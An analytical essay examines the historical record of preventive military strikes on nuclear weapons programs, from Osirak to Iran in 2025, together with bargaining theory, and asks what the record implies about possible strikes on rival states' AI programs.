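# Why preventive strikes on weapons programs have hit only weak, non-nuclear states

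## What a preventive strike is and what the record is used to argue

On June 7, 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor in southeastern Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor, bought from France, was only for scientific research, but Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute at West Point writes that Israel was convinced it supported a secret weapons program. In 1963 and 1964, the United States had studied an attack on China's nuclear program for similar reasons. It did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Neither Iraq nor China had a nuclear weapon when Israel and the United States were deciding whether to strike.

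Both programs were candidates for a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop or delay a capability that a rival might use later, made when no attack by the rival is imminent. States have carried out few such strikes on nuclear programs in peacetime, all against Iraq, Syria or Iran. Governments also considered striking programs in China, Israel and Pakistan but decided against it. This record has drawn new interest because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. A government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it defenseless might consider bombing the rival's data centers first. The political scientist Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), regards preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant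 to the AGI race. No government is known to have bombed a rival's AI program to keep it from succeeding, so the evidence has to come from the nuclear cases.

### Prevention and preemption

The standard distinction between preemptive and preventive attacks is based on what the attacker fears. In *Striking First*, a study of mostly American and Israeli decisions since 1945, Mueller, Castillo and colleagues (2006) call an attack preemptive when the attacker believes that the enemy is about to attack and wants to strike first rather than second. An attack is preventive when the danger is further off and the attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, usually because it expects the military balance to move in the enemy's favor. Their archetype of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. They call the strike on Osirak a "classic preventive attack" and also class the American-led invasion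 of Iraq in 2003 as preventive.

A category that includes both a single air raid and the conquest of a country is too broad for comparing cases. *Preventive Attack in the 1990s?* (Prebeck 1993), a thesis by a US Air Force major, separates preventive strikes from preventive wars. A preventive strike, which Prebeck calls a "preventive attack", is a short, isolated operation to remove one capability, while a preventive war seeks a military decision. Prebeck warns that the attacker does not control which of the two it gets, because if the enemy fights on, the attacker must either walk away or commit more forces. Several of the later cases support this warning or cast doubt on it. He also quotes a useful test from the political scientist Stephen Van Evera for telling preemption from prevention. In preemption, either side gains by going first. In prevention, the side with the growing program wants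 to delay war because its position is improving, and its opponent wants war soon for the same reason.

The difference also matters in law. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law has long gone somewhat further. As Karnavas summarizes it in *The Israeli Strike on Iran*, a state may act against a threat so imminent that it leaves "no moment for deliberation", a standard that dates from the *Caroline* affair of 1837. On the common reading, a preemptive attack can therefore be lawful, while a preventive one needs Security Council authorization.

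Lawyers dispute this from both sides. Mary Ellen O'Connell of Notre Dame, interviewed for the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, says that even a preemptive strike is illegal without the Security Council's approval. *Striking First* describes proposals to permit force when a state is about to lose its last chance to head off a threat, which was roughly Israel's position on Osirak. None of these proposals had won wide acceptance by 2006, and most legal scholars then denied that a graver threat makes a first strike any more lawful. A strike that other governments regard as illegal does the attacker more political damage, so governments have a reason to describe preventive strikes as preemptive ones.

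Israel's account of its attack on Iran on June 13, 2025, shows how hard it can be to tell preemption from prevention. The Israeli military's first statement, quoted in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, called the operation "preemptive" and said it targeted Iran's nuclear program. Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, then sent the Security Council a fuller justification by Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar wrote that Iranian missile and proxy attacks were imminent, which would make the operation preemptive. He also called it the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, which is a preventive rationale.

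The two countries may also have already been at war. Sa'ar's letter suggests this with its long list of earlier Iranian attacks. Dorothy Shea, who signed the *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (2025) on behalf of the United States, was more explicit, calling Israel's attack "the latest stage of this international armed conflict". The Just Security essay defends this view. Iran's proxies had been fighting Israel for some 20 months, Iran itself had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024, and Iranian leaders kept threatening more. If a war was under way, Israel did not need a new self-defense justification for each operation, although the force still had to be necessary and proportionate. The essay's main opponent, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, replies that Israeli leaders themselves said the purpose was to stop a future nuclear attack.

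The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* accepts the claim of imminence, relying on intelligence that Israel invoked. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, holds that any "last window" argument works only if Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed themselves to using a nuclear weapon once they had one, and no peaceful alternative remained. No public evidence shows such a commitment, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* points out that negotiations were still going on when Israel attacked.

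Legal questions aside, the stated aims mostly settle how to classify the attack. Shea said the American strikes of June 22 were meant to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. Sa'ar based his case against the missile program partly on Iran's plan to build 10,000 missiles over three years. Iran was already enriching uranium, but it had not yet built a nuclear weapon or the 10,000 planned missiles. The attack was therefore mainly preventive, even if some of the strikes on missile forces were also meant to head off an attack that Israel expected soon. It is less clear that the attack took place in peacetime. If a war was already under way, Iran does not belong in the peacetime record, which would leave only Iraq and Syria. Including Iran makes for a harder test, since it is the strongest of the three.

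### Weak, non-nuclear and great-power states

In this argument, a weak state is one whose conventional forces are clearly inferior to those of a named attacker. The label therefore depends on the attacker, and Iran counts as weak against the United States even though it is strong relative to most of its neighbors.

A non-nuclear state is one without a usable nuclear weapon at the time in question, whatever treaties it has signed. Iran was non-nuclear in June 2025 despite its stock of highly enriched uranium. A state that has just acquired its first few weapons has a nascent arsenal, which an attacker might still hope to destroy before anyone uses it. Sullivan explains that once the target has tested a weapon, a failed attack may bring a nuclear reply. Waiting for certainty about a program therefore means waiting until a strike is far more dangerous. The stage after a nascent arsenal is second-strike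 capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

A great power is a state able to fight a major war against any other, which here means mainly the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, and China. Great powers and nuclear powers overlap only partly. North Korea has nuclear weapons but is not a great power, and China in 1963 was a great power that did not yet have them. It is also hard to say how weak China was then. It could not strike the American mainland, but its army had fought American forces to a stalemate in Korea a decade earlier.

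### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the choice between them affects what an air raid can achieve.

Plutonium is made in reactors. Ordinary uranium fuel is mostly uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. The state then removes the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically in a reprocessing plant. A reactor is large, takes years to build and cannot be moved, so if a country has only one, losing it may halt the program for years. An attacker also has reason to strike before the reactor starts up, because bombing one that has been running can spread radioactive material. Israel cited this danger as a reason for the timing of its 1981 attack on Osirak, which had not yet started up.

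The other route begins with natural uranium, of which less than 1 percent is the isotope uranium-235. Weapons designers usually want around 90 percent. Early enrichment programs relied heavily on gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through long series of porous barriers in enormous buildings and uses a great deal of electricity. Most later programs have used centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller, and a state can put it underground or build a second one elsewhere. Bombing does not remove the engineers' knowledge, and it may miss the uranium already enriched. For these reasons, reconstitution, or rebuilding a program after an attack, is generally easier along the centrifuge route.

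An attacker cannot reliably tell from either route whether a state is seeking weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants also serve civilian power and research. It therefore has to judge the state's intentions as well as its facilities. Sullivan observes that every successful weapons program has drawn on civilian nuclear capability.

### The argument in four premises

Put in its plainest form, the argument from the nuclear record to AI runs as follows.

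1. In peacetime, states have carried out preventive strikes only on weaker, non-nuclear states.
2. Governments considered strikes on stronger or nuclear-armed states and rejected them.
3. The target's power to retaliate explains the difference.
4. The leading AI states, the United States and China, have that power.

The conclusion is that a strike on a great power's AI effort (its data centers, chips, power supply, models and people) is unlikely.

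A single peacetime strike on a nuclear-armed state, or on one whose conventional forces were not clearly inferior, would refute premise 1. The premise does not claim that every weak state gets attacked, so a weak state whose program was left alone would not count against it. Three target countries are also very few to base a rule on, and the next strike could be an exception.

Premise 2 needs documentary evidence that leaders with the authority to order a strike considered one and rejected it. Military staffs write plans for many things that no leader wants to do, and if a government never seriously wanted to strike, its restraint isn't evidence of deterrence. The cases also have to fit the premise. Prebeck's examples, American talk of preventive war on the Soviet Union around 1950 and Soviet consideration of an attack on China in 1969, fit fairly well. China in 1963 fits badly because it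 was neither nuclear-armed nor stronger than the United States.

Premise 3 is the hardest to support because it is a claim about causes, which the pattern in the first two premises cannot establish. Leaders may have held back because they could not destroy the target, because a great power whose support they needed objected, or because they expected too much political damage. When the target has nuclear weapons, inability to destroy it is hard to separate from fear of retaliation. Prebeck concluded that the United States could not guarantee the removal of every nuclear weapon in a single attack, and the target could retaliate with any that survived. Rejected strikes on non-nuclear states are better evidence because they avoid this problem. China in 1963 could not have answered with a nuclear weapon of its own, so if fear of retaliation held Washington back, it must have feared something else,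 such as a conventional war in Asia or a Soviet response. Premise 3 fails if the records show that leaders mostly gave up their plans for reasons other than fear of retaliation. It would also be weakened if leaders went ahead with strikes despite expecting severe retaliation.

The same dispute has arisen over AI. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that threats to attack a rival's AI program lack credibility because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This supports the same conclusion as the argument from fear of retaliation, but for a different reason. The difference matters because concentrating an AI program in a few giant sites would make it less safe if its protection came from being spread out, but not if it came from fear of retaliation.

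Premise 4 would be false if one of the two states lost its second-strike capability. James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could cause this, since no state could test a disarming first strike in advance and the defender could adapt with decoys and other means of delivery. Even if the premise is true, it may not cover every kind of attack. Mueller thinks that nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks on American or Chinese AI infrastructure. But a limited or ambiguous attack below some threshold would carry little risk of a nuclear response, and nobody can be sure beforehand where that threshold lies. Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack on AI loosely, to include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. The nuclear record as defined here includes only open armed strikes, so the conclusion applies only to those.

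Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion assumes that leaders will weigh AI much as their predecessors weighed the bomb. Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than its actual powers. A government convinced that losing the race meant losing its place as a major power might take risks that no government took to stop a reactor. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, still judge the probability of preventive war over AGI to be low in absolute terms. However, they find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The more likely attacker would then be the leader in the race, much as the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal when it studied an attack on China.

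## The cases: strikes carried out, strikes planned and programs left alone

Counts of past attacks on nuclear programs vary widely. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* finds more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in non-nuclear states since 1941. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center, 2011) counts "arguably only three": the Allied attacks on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It includes only attacks aimed narrowly at nuclear infrastructure, so it leaves out strikes on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War.

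Premise 1 is about peacetime, so wartime attacks cannot refute it, but they help to show how much the premise depends on that restriction. The table therefore includes them, along with strikes that governments considered but did not carry out. Most entries come from Fuhrmann, who wrote before the attacks on Iran. The information on American plans against Pakistan comes from *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack* (Dolzikova 2025), a Royal United Services Institute paper.

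| Attacker | Target | Year | Peace or war | Target's nuclear status | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and its allies | Germany (plant in Norway) | 1942–44 | War | Non-nuclear | Heavy-water production disrupted |
| Iran | Iraq (Osirak) | 1980 | War | Non-nuclear | Minor damage |
| Israel | Iraq (Osirak) | 1981 | Peace | Non-nuclear | Reactor destroyed |
| Iraq | Iran (Bushehr) | From 1984 | War | Non-nuclear | Varying damage over several raids |
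| United States | Iraq (many sites) | 1991 | War | Non-nuclear | Some sites badly damaged, others missed |
| Iraq | Israel (Dimona) | 1991 | War | Nuclear-armed | Missiles missed |
| United States | Iraq (Zaafaraniyah) | 1993 | Unclear | Non-nuclear | One enrichment method set back |
| United States, Britain | Iraq | 1998 | Unclear | Non-nuclear | Apparently one relevant plant targeted |
| Israel | Syria (al-Kibar) | 2007 | Peace | Non-nuclear | Reactor wrecked |
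| Israel, United States | Iran | 2025, 2026 | Disputed in 2025, war in 2026 | Non-nuclear | Sites damaged, length of delay disputed |
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950s | Peace | Nuclear-armed | Not carried out |
| United States | China | Early 1960s | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out |
| Egypt, perhaps with Soviet help | Israel (Dimona) | 1967 | Crisis | Non-nuclear, in Fuhrmann's judgment | Not carried out |
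| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Border crisis | Nuclear-armed | Not carried out |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out; Washington would not help |
| United States | Pakistan (Kahuta) | 1970s | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out |
| Israel | Iraq | 1977 | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out; Iran would not join |
| Libya | Israel (Dimona) | 1981 | Peace | Nuclear-armed | Not carried out; no partner |
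| India, with Israel | Pakistan (Kahuta) | 1982–87 | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 | Crisis | Non-nuclear, in Fuhrmann's judgment | Not carried out |
| South Korea | North Korea (Yongbyon) | 1991 | Peace | Non-nuclear | Not carried out |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Crisis | Non-nuclear | Not carried out; a diplomatic deal followed |

Some of these labels are debatable. Fuhrmann treats India in 1984 as not yet having nuclear weapons, although it had tested a device ten years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* describes Iran in June 2025 as on the threshold of a weapon, but US intelligence agencies judged that it was not building one. Davenport's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports early assessments that the strikes may have set the program back by only months.

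The outcome of the 2026 war is still open. In mid-November, CBS News' *U.N. agency pushes for access to key Iran nuclear site* said major hostilities had ended in the summer, but President Trump acknowledged that the war was not over. The United States had bombed Iranian air defenses again about a week earlier, according to Ynetnews' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026).

### What leads states to attack, or to think about it

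The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a systematic study of these cases in 2007, after the Israeli raid on Syria. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they say they collected every attack on nuclear facilities since 1941, in war or peace, and every known case in which a country seriously considered attacking but decided against it. Their resulting statistical analysis, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers 1941 to 2000. It examines when states target countries that have no nuclear weapons, so it excludes cases like that of the Soviet Union and China in 1969.

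A list of attacks alone would omit the occasions when leaders wanted to strike and something stopped them, so it is sensible to include strikes that never happened. But it is harder to establish that a government seriously considered a strike than that it carried one out, and Fuhrmann's examples show very different degrees of commitment. Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to attack Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and India called off the raid at the "last minute". The Kennedy administration's options against China included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The Soviet Union got as far as asking the United States for help against a South African plant. Libya hoped to hit Israel's Dimona reactor in revenge for Osirak, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest. The Indian and American cases are much stronger evidence for premise 2 than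 the Libyan one.

Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that the most important factor in decisions about preventive strikes is how threatening a particular country's bomb would be. A history of violent conflict raises the threat, because the potential attacker fears that its rival would use the bomb to settle the old dispute. A highly autocratic government raises it too, since legislatures, courts and voters can do little to restrain its leaders. Divergent foreign policy interests also raise it.

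They found very little support for the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds states back. Dolzikova, summarizing the results, reports no statistically significant correlation between the risk of either and the decision to strike. Taken at face value, this counts against premise 3, which holds that the target's power to retaliate explains why states bombed some programs and not others.

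The result is weaker evidence against premise 3 than it seems. The targets had no nuclear weapons, so the retaliation in question was conventional, and the finding cannot show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks. Grouping attacks that were seriously considered with those carried out also makes deterrence harder to detect. A government that plans a strike but drops it for fear of war has been deterred, yet such data count it as willing to strike.

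Fuhrmann writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, and that India did not attack Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or announced justification. Israel then bombed it alone despite the prospect of condemnation, which fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's view that states accept worse consequences when they feel more threatened.

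In 2012 the two researchers applied their results to Iran. They expected talk of military action because Iran was authoritarian, but thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. They also doubted that bombing would do much damage, because the program was dispersed and might include secret sites. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025 despite the program's dispersal. The Israeli attack is consistent with the finding that past conflict makes strikes more likely, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024.

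A study summarized in Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* found that states were more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack when intelligence estimates put a bomb near than when they put it more than four years away. Yet Braut-Hegghammer observed in 2011 that the actual attacks had hit states suspected of developing a nuclear option, not states on the verge of a weapon. Iran in 2025 was an exception to this pattern. One likely reason for the pattern is that an advanced program has more sites to destroy.

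### Strikes during wars

Germany is the clearest case of a great power whose nuclear weapons program came under attack. Its scientists needed heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. The Allies believed that the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway was the program's main chokepoint. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant. Fuhrmann puts the delay at a few months, while Dolzikova writes that the bombing destroyed the facility. When Germany tried to move heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them.

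The Allies were already at war with Germany when they carried out the Norwegian raids, so they did not risk starting a war, as a peacetime attacker would. The raids are therefore weak evidence about whether any state would bomb a great power's program in peacetime.

Iran became willing to strike Iraq's nuclear program once the two countries were at war. In 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. Days after Saddam Hussein invaded in September 1980, Iranian jets attacked Osirak on their way home from another raid. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant repeatedly from March 1984. The Bushehr raids were probably not preventive, since they were part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets.

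In 1991 the United States attacked Iraq's nuclear sites, including the large research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, with far greater means. Many bombs still missed, and some facilities survived partly because the Americans did not know they existed or where they were. Even a far stronger attacker in an open war could not count on finding the whole program.

Nuclear weapons also have not reliably protected nuclear sites once a war has begun. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, though none came close. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked the Kursk and Novovoronezh nuclear power plants in Russia, according to the EurAsian Times. The plants were not part of a weapons program that Ukraine hoped to stop. But if that report is right, Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter a weaker enemy from attacking them with conventional weapons.

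Two later operations against Iraq fall somewhere between war and peace. On January 17, 1993, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing United Nations inspections. The strike significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnetic fields to sort uranium isotopes. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, with the stated aim of degrading its weapons of mass destruction. Only one target, a plant housing machine tools useful for developing centrifuges, seems to have been relevant to the nuclear program.

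Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012 that only two peacetime strikes had occurred since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, so they evidently did not count the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq. Including those would raise the total to four but add no new target country, and Iraq was weak and non-nuclear both times.

### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 had a preventive motive. RAND's *Striking First* recounts that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, American leaders revised national security strategy to give more weight to terrorist groups and the states that might arm them. They also promised to use opportunities to strike at potential adversaries. Whitlark's *All options on the table* (2021) compares presidents' decisions about preventive war against nuclear programs, including George W. Bush's.

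In Prebeck's terms, the invasion was still a preventive war, since the United States set out to defeat Iraq and remove its government, so it does not belong in a list of preventive strikes. There was also little left to strike, since Dolzikova dates the end of Iraq's nuclear program to the Gulf War. Including the invasion would not contradict premise 1, because Iraq was still weak and non-nuclear in 2003. But leaving it out means the premise understates what a frightened government may do, since the United States fought a full-scale war partly over a program that no longer existed.

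### Programs left alone

Many weak, non-nuclear states pursued or considered the bomb without anyone planning to attack them. Fuhrmann calls it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British facilities in the early 1950s to delay Britain's bomb. Britain was weaker than the United States and at first had no nuclear weapon, but it was an ally. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, yet Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between the two countries. In other cases, the threatened state lacked the means to attack. Zambia might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it could hardly have destroyed South Africa's facilities by itself.

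Weakness therefore made a state a target only if a capable enemy also felt threatened by it. The type of government may matter too. Every strike that Fuhrmann found on a non-nuclear state hit a non-democracy, and so did the later attacks on Iran. Democracies were not entirely safe, since Egypt planned to attack Israel and Pakistan considered attacking India. But the completed peacetime strikes fit the rule that states bomb only autocracies as well as they fit premise 1. The two rules have different implications for China today, which is an autocracy with nuclear weapons.

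Part of premise 1 is also true almost by definition, because a strike meant to stop a country from getting its first bomb has to target a non-nuclear state. That part can be tested only where governments considered attacking an existing arsenal, as some Americans did with the Soviet Union in the 1950s and Soviet leaders did with China in 1969. The claim about weakness has even fewer tests, because strong states without the bomb have rarely had programs that another state wanted to destroy in peacetime, and the closest case is China in the early 1960s.

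Premise 1 holds only in a narrow form. Since 1941, every known open attack on a nuclear program outside a war already under way has been against a country that had no usable nuclear weapon and whose conventional forces were clearly weaker than the attacker's. Iran, which could hit Israel with hundreds of missiles, comes closest to an exception.

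## When a strike looks worthwhile: the theory of preventive attack

Even when a strike succeeds, the attacker loses something and the target loses more. Both governments could usually do better with a deal in which the target limits its program and gets something in return. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) treats the central puzzle about war in general as why states sometimes fail to reach a settlement that both should prefer to fighting. He explains preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

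### The commitment problem

In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something of value, such as territory or influence, worth 1 in each period. A makes a demand in every period, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher p₂ in all later ones. War costs B an amount c_B, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states value the next period relative to the present one. B attacks in the first period, whatever A offers, if

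δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the size of the power shift. The right side is B's losses from fighting a war, scaled down mainly because B would suffer them once but would have to live with its weaker position permanently.

A hypothetical example shows why bargaining fails. Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.6, that war reduces B's payoff by 2, and that δ is 0.9, which makes permanent control of everything worth 10. B can expect 8 − 2 = 6 from fighting at once, while A can expect at most 2. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave B 70 percent, which would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A. But from the second period on, A could demand 80 percent, and B would do no better by fighting. Even if A gave up everything in the first period to compensate, the whole deal would be worth only 2.8 to B, so B attacks at once to get the expected 6.

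Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions, and B need not fear that A will attack it later. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over oil, though it still would not have invaded the United States. A government may likewise want to destroy a rival's nuclear program without expecting the rival ever to use a bomb, because the bomb would make the rival harder to coerce.

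Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid power shifts cause the trouble. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each small change as it comes. Powell also gives a simpler condition for war, in which fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

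Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the value at stake, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to make an attack worthwhile. If war would destroy half or more, no power shift is large enough, since a probability cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points. In this theory, nuclear retaliation matters because it gives the attacker reason to expect that war would destroy most of what it wants to keep.

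The theory readily allows for preventive war between strong states that lack nuclear weapons. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. According to the political scientist Jack Levy, German military leaders in 1914 were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they could no longer win a two-front war against Russia and France.

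One way to avoid an attack is for the rising state to give up the source of its future strength. In a nuclear dispute, that might mean dismantling centrifuges or shipping enriched uranium abroad. Bas and Coe model such deals and find them possible only where damaging conflict would otherwise follow. Deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or close to success, and less likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will turn down an early deal and keep building.

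These models describe wars that settle a dispute permanently. An air raid usually only delays a weapons program, and if the target rebuilds, the attacker faces the same commitment problem again a few years later. The case for a strike is therefore weaker than the case for a war that would end the threat with the same losses to the attacker, although a strike normally involves much smaller losses.

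### Open programs, hidden programs and weak states

Fearon and Powell take the coming power shift as given, but governments choose whether to start a weapons program. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro include that choice in their model in *Known Unknowns* (2014). The rising state decides whether to invest in a weapon that will strengthen it only after a delay, during which its rival can attack.

If the rival can see the investment, war does not occur. The rising state does not invest in a weapon that would shift power by more than a preventive war would cost, because it knows its rival would attack. If the shift would be smaller, the state can invest safely, and its rival adjusts to the new balance.

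Secrecy removes this stability. If the rival never attacked without proof, the state would have every reason to build in secret. But the rival would always attack a state that always built in secret, and would have no reason to attack one that never did. So the state sometimes builds and the rival sometimes attacks on suspicion, and some of those attacks hit states with no program. Debs and Monteiro's main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

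In their model, where the threat of attack works best, no program begins and no strike follows. A list of strikes therefore leaves out the threat's successes.

The model also helps to explain why the targets have been weak. With a bomb, a country that its enemy could easily invade may go from near-certain defeat to being too dangerous to attack. A bomb adds less to the security of a country whose conventional forces can already hold off an enemy. The weaker the state, then, the larger the power shift and the stronger its enemy's reason to strike before the weapon is ready. This predicts strikes on weak states without relying on nuclear deterrence.

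Fighting a weak state also brings smaller losses. In Fearon's inequality, p₁ does not appear on the right side, so the shift needed to cause war does not depend on how strong the rising state is at the outset. *Unfair fights* (Schub 2017) changes two of the model's assumptions. It assumes that losses in war are greater against a stronger enemy, and that leaders dislike uncertainty about the outcome, which is greatest when the two sides are evenly matched. Under these assumptions, a smaller shift is enough to justify attacking a weak state than one near parity.

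Schub then tested the idea on pairs of rivals in which one was pursuing nuclear weapons. An early version of the study, presented as a poster, has 113 such observations. Moving from a nearly even balance of power, like that between Egypt and Iraq, to a lopsided one, like that between the United States and Iraq, raised the estimated probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16 percent. Schub considers this good news for relations between the United States and China, because when two states are nearly equal, only a large shift in power would make bargaining fail.

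The estimate fits both explanations, because a weak state's bomb causes a larger power shift and an attacker loses less in a war against a weak state. Schub acknowledges that the estimate has a weakness, because states do not start nuclear programs at random. A weak state with a powerful enemy may seek a bomb because it already expects to be attacked. An attacker also loses less partly because a weak state can do little to hit back, so Schub's argument still relies in part on fear of retaliation, though not nuclear retaliation.

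We would expect strikes to hit only weak, non-nuclear states if nuclear deterrence works, but also if leaders cared only about shifts in power and the losses they would suffer in a conventional war. This is a problem for premise 3, the claim that fear of retaliation explains the pattern.

### A simple decision rule

A rough rule makes it easier to see how the various reasons for restraint combine. A government should strike if

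s × L > C + r × H

L is the loss the attacker fears if the program succeeds, and s is the share of that loss that a strike would prevent. C is the strike's direct burden on the attacker, including political damage. r is the chance of serious retaliation, and H is the harm that retaliation would do. The table applies the rule to two imaginary targets. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

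| | Isolated reactor | Nuclear-armed great power |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss averted (s) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Feared loss (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Direct cost (C) | 5 | 20 |
| Chance of retaliation (r) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Harm from retaliation (H) | 50 | 1,000 |
| Benefit (s × L) | 70 | 30 |
| Total cost (C + r × H) | 10 | 320 |
| Strike? | Yes | No |

The reactor is an easy case because the attacker could be wrong by a factor of six about any one number and the strike would still be worthwhile.

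For the great power, a strike would become worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation fell below 1 percent or the feared loss exceeded about 1,067. An attacker might think a nuclear reply to a conventional raid unlikely, since that reply could bring nuclear retaliation in turn, but to meet the first condition it would have to be more than 99 percent sure. To meet the second, it would have to regard the program's success as slightly worse than the retaliation itself.

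In the table's great-power case, fear of retaliation prevents the strike, because the benefit of 30 would otherwise exceed the direct cost of 20. But if the program were so dispersed that a strike would avert only a tenth of the loss, the benefit would fall to 10, and the strike would not be worthwhile even if the target could not retaliate. An ally's threat to cut off aid could have the same effect by raising C. All three governments would look equally deterred to an outside observer.

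L also includes the cost of deterring the rival, not just the chance that it will use its weapon. Powell points out that deterring an enemy forever can cost more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of maintaining a permanent advantage over the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government". In that case, Eisenhower thought, the country might have a duty to consider starting a war at the best moment. He apparently believed that deterrence would work but was troubled by having to pay for it indefinitely.

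### What the rule leaves out

Leaders have to guess at every number in the rule. The reactor example assumes that the program exists. If the attacker is unsure, it has to multiply the benefit by the probability that its suspicion is correct, and a strike still looks worthwhile at any probability above about 14 percent. The less the attacker expects to lose from a strike, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it, so weak states run the greatest risk of an attack based on bad intelligence. The chance of retaliation is also hard to estimate. A target has reason to exaggerate its willingness to hit back, so the attacker may dismiss a real threat.

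Two leaders can also judge the same facts differently. Whitlark argues that individual leaders' beliefs help explain when governments choose preventive force, and that the distribution of power alone does not. A Carnegie Endowment review (2018) of an earlier article of hers gives the example of China's nuclear program. John F. Kennedy was deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons and considered a range of military options. Lyndon Johnson was more optimistic and seems to have dropped those options just before China's first test. In terms of the rule, Kennedy's L was larger than Johnson's.

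The rule also treats the state as a single actor. Powell shows that if winning a war would improve a governing faction's chances of staying in power, the faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country. It is more tempted to do so when victory is likely, losses would be small and holding office is valuable. The first two conditions again favor attacks on weak targets, so domestic politics could produce much the same pattern that the power-shift argument predicts.

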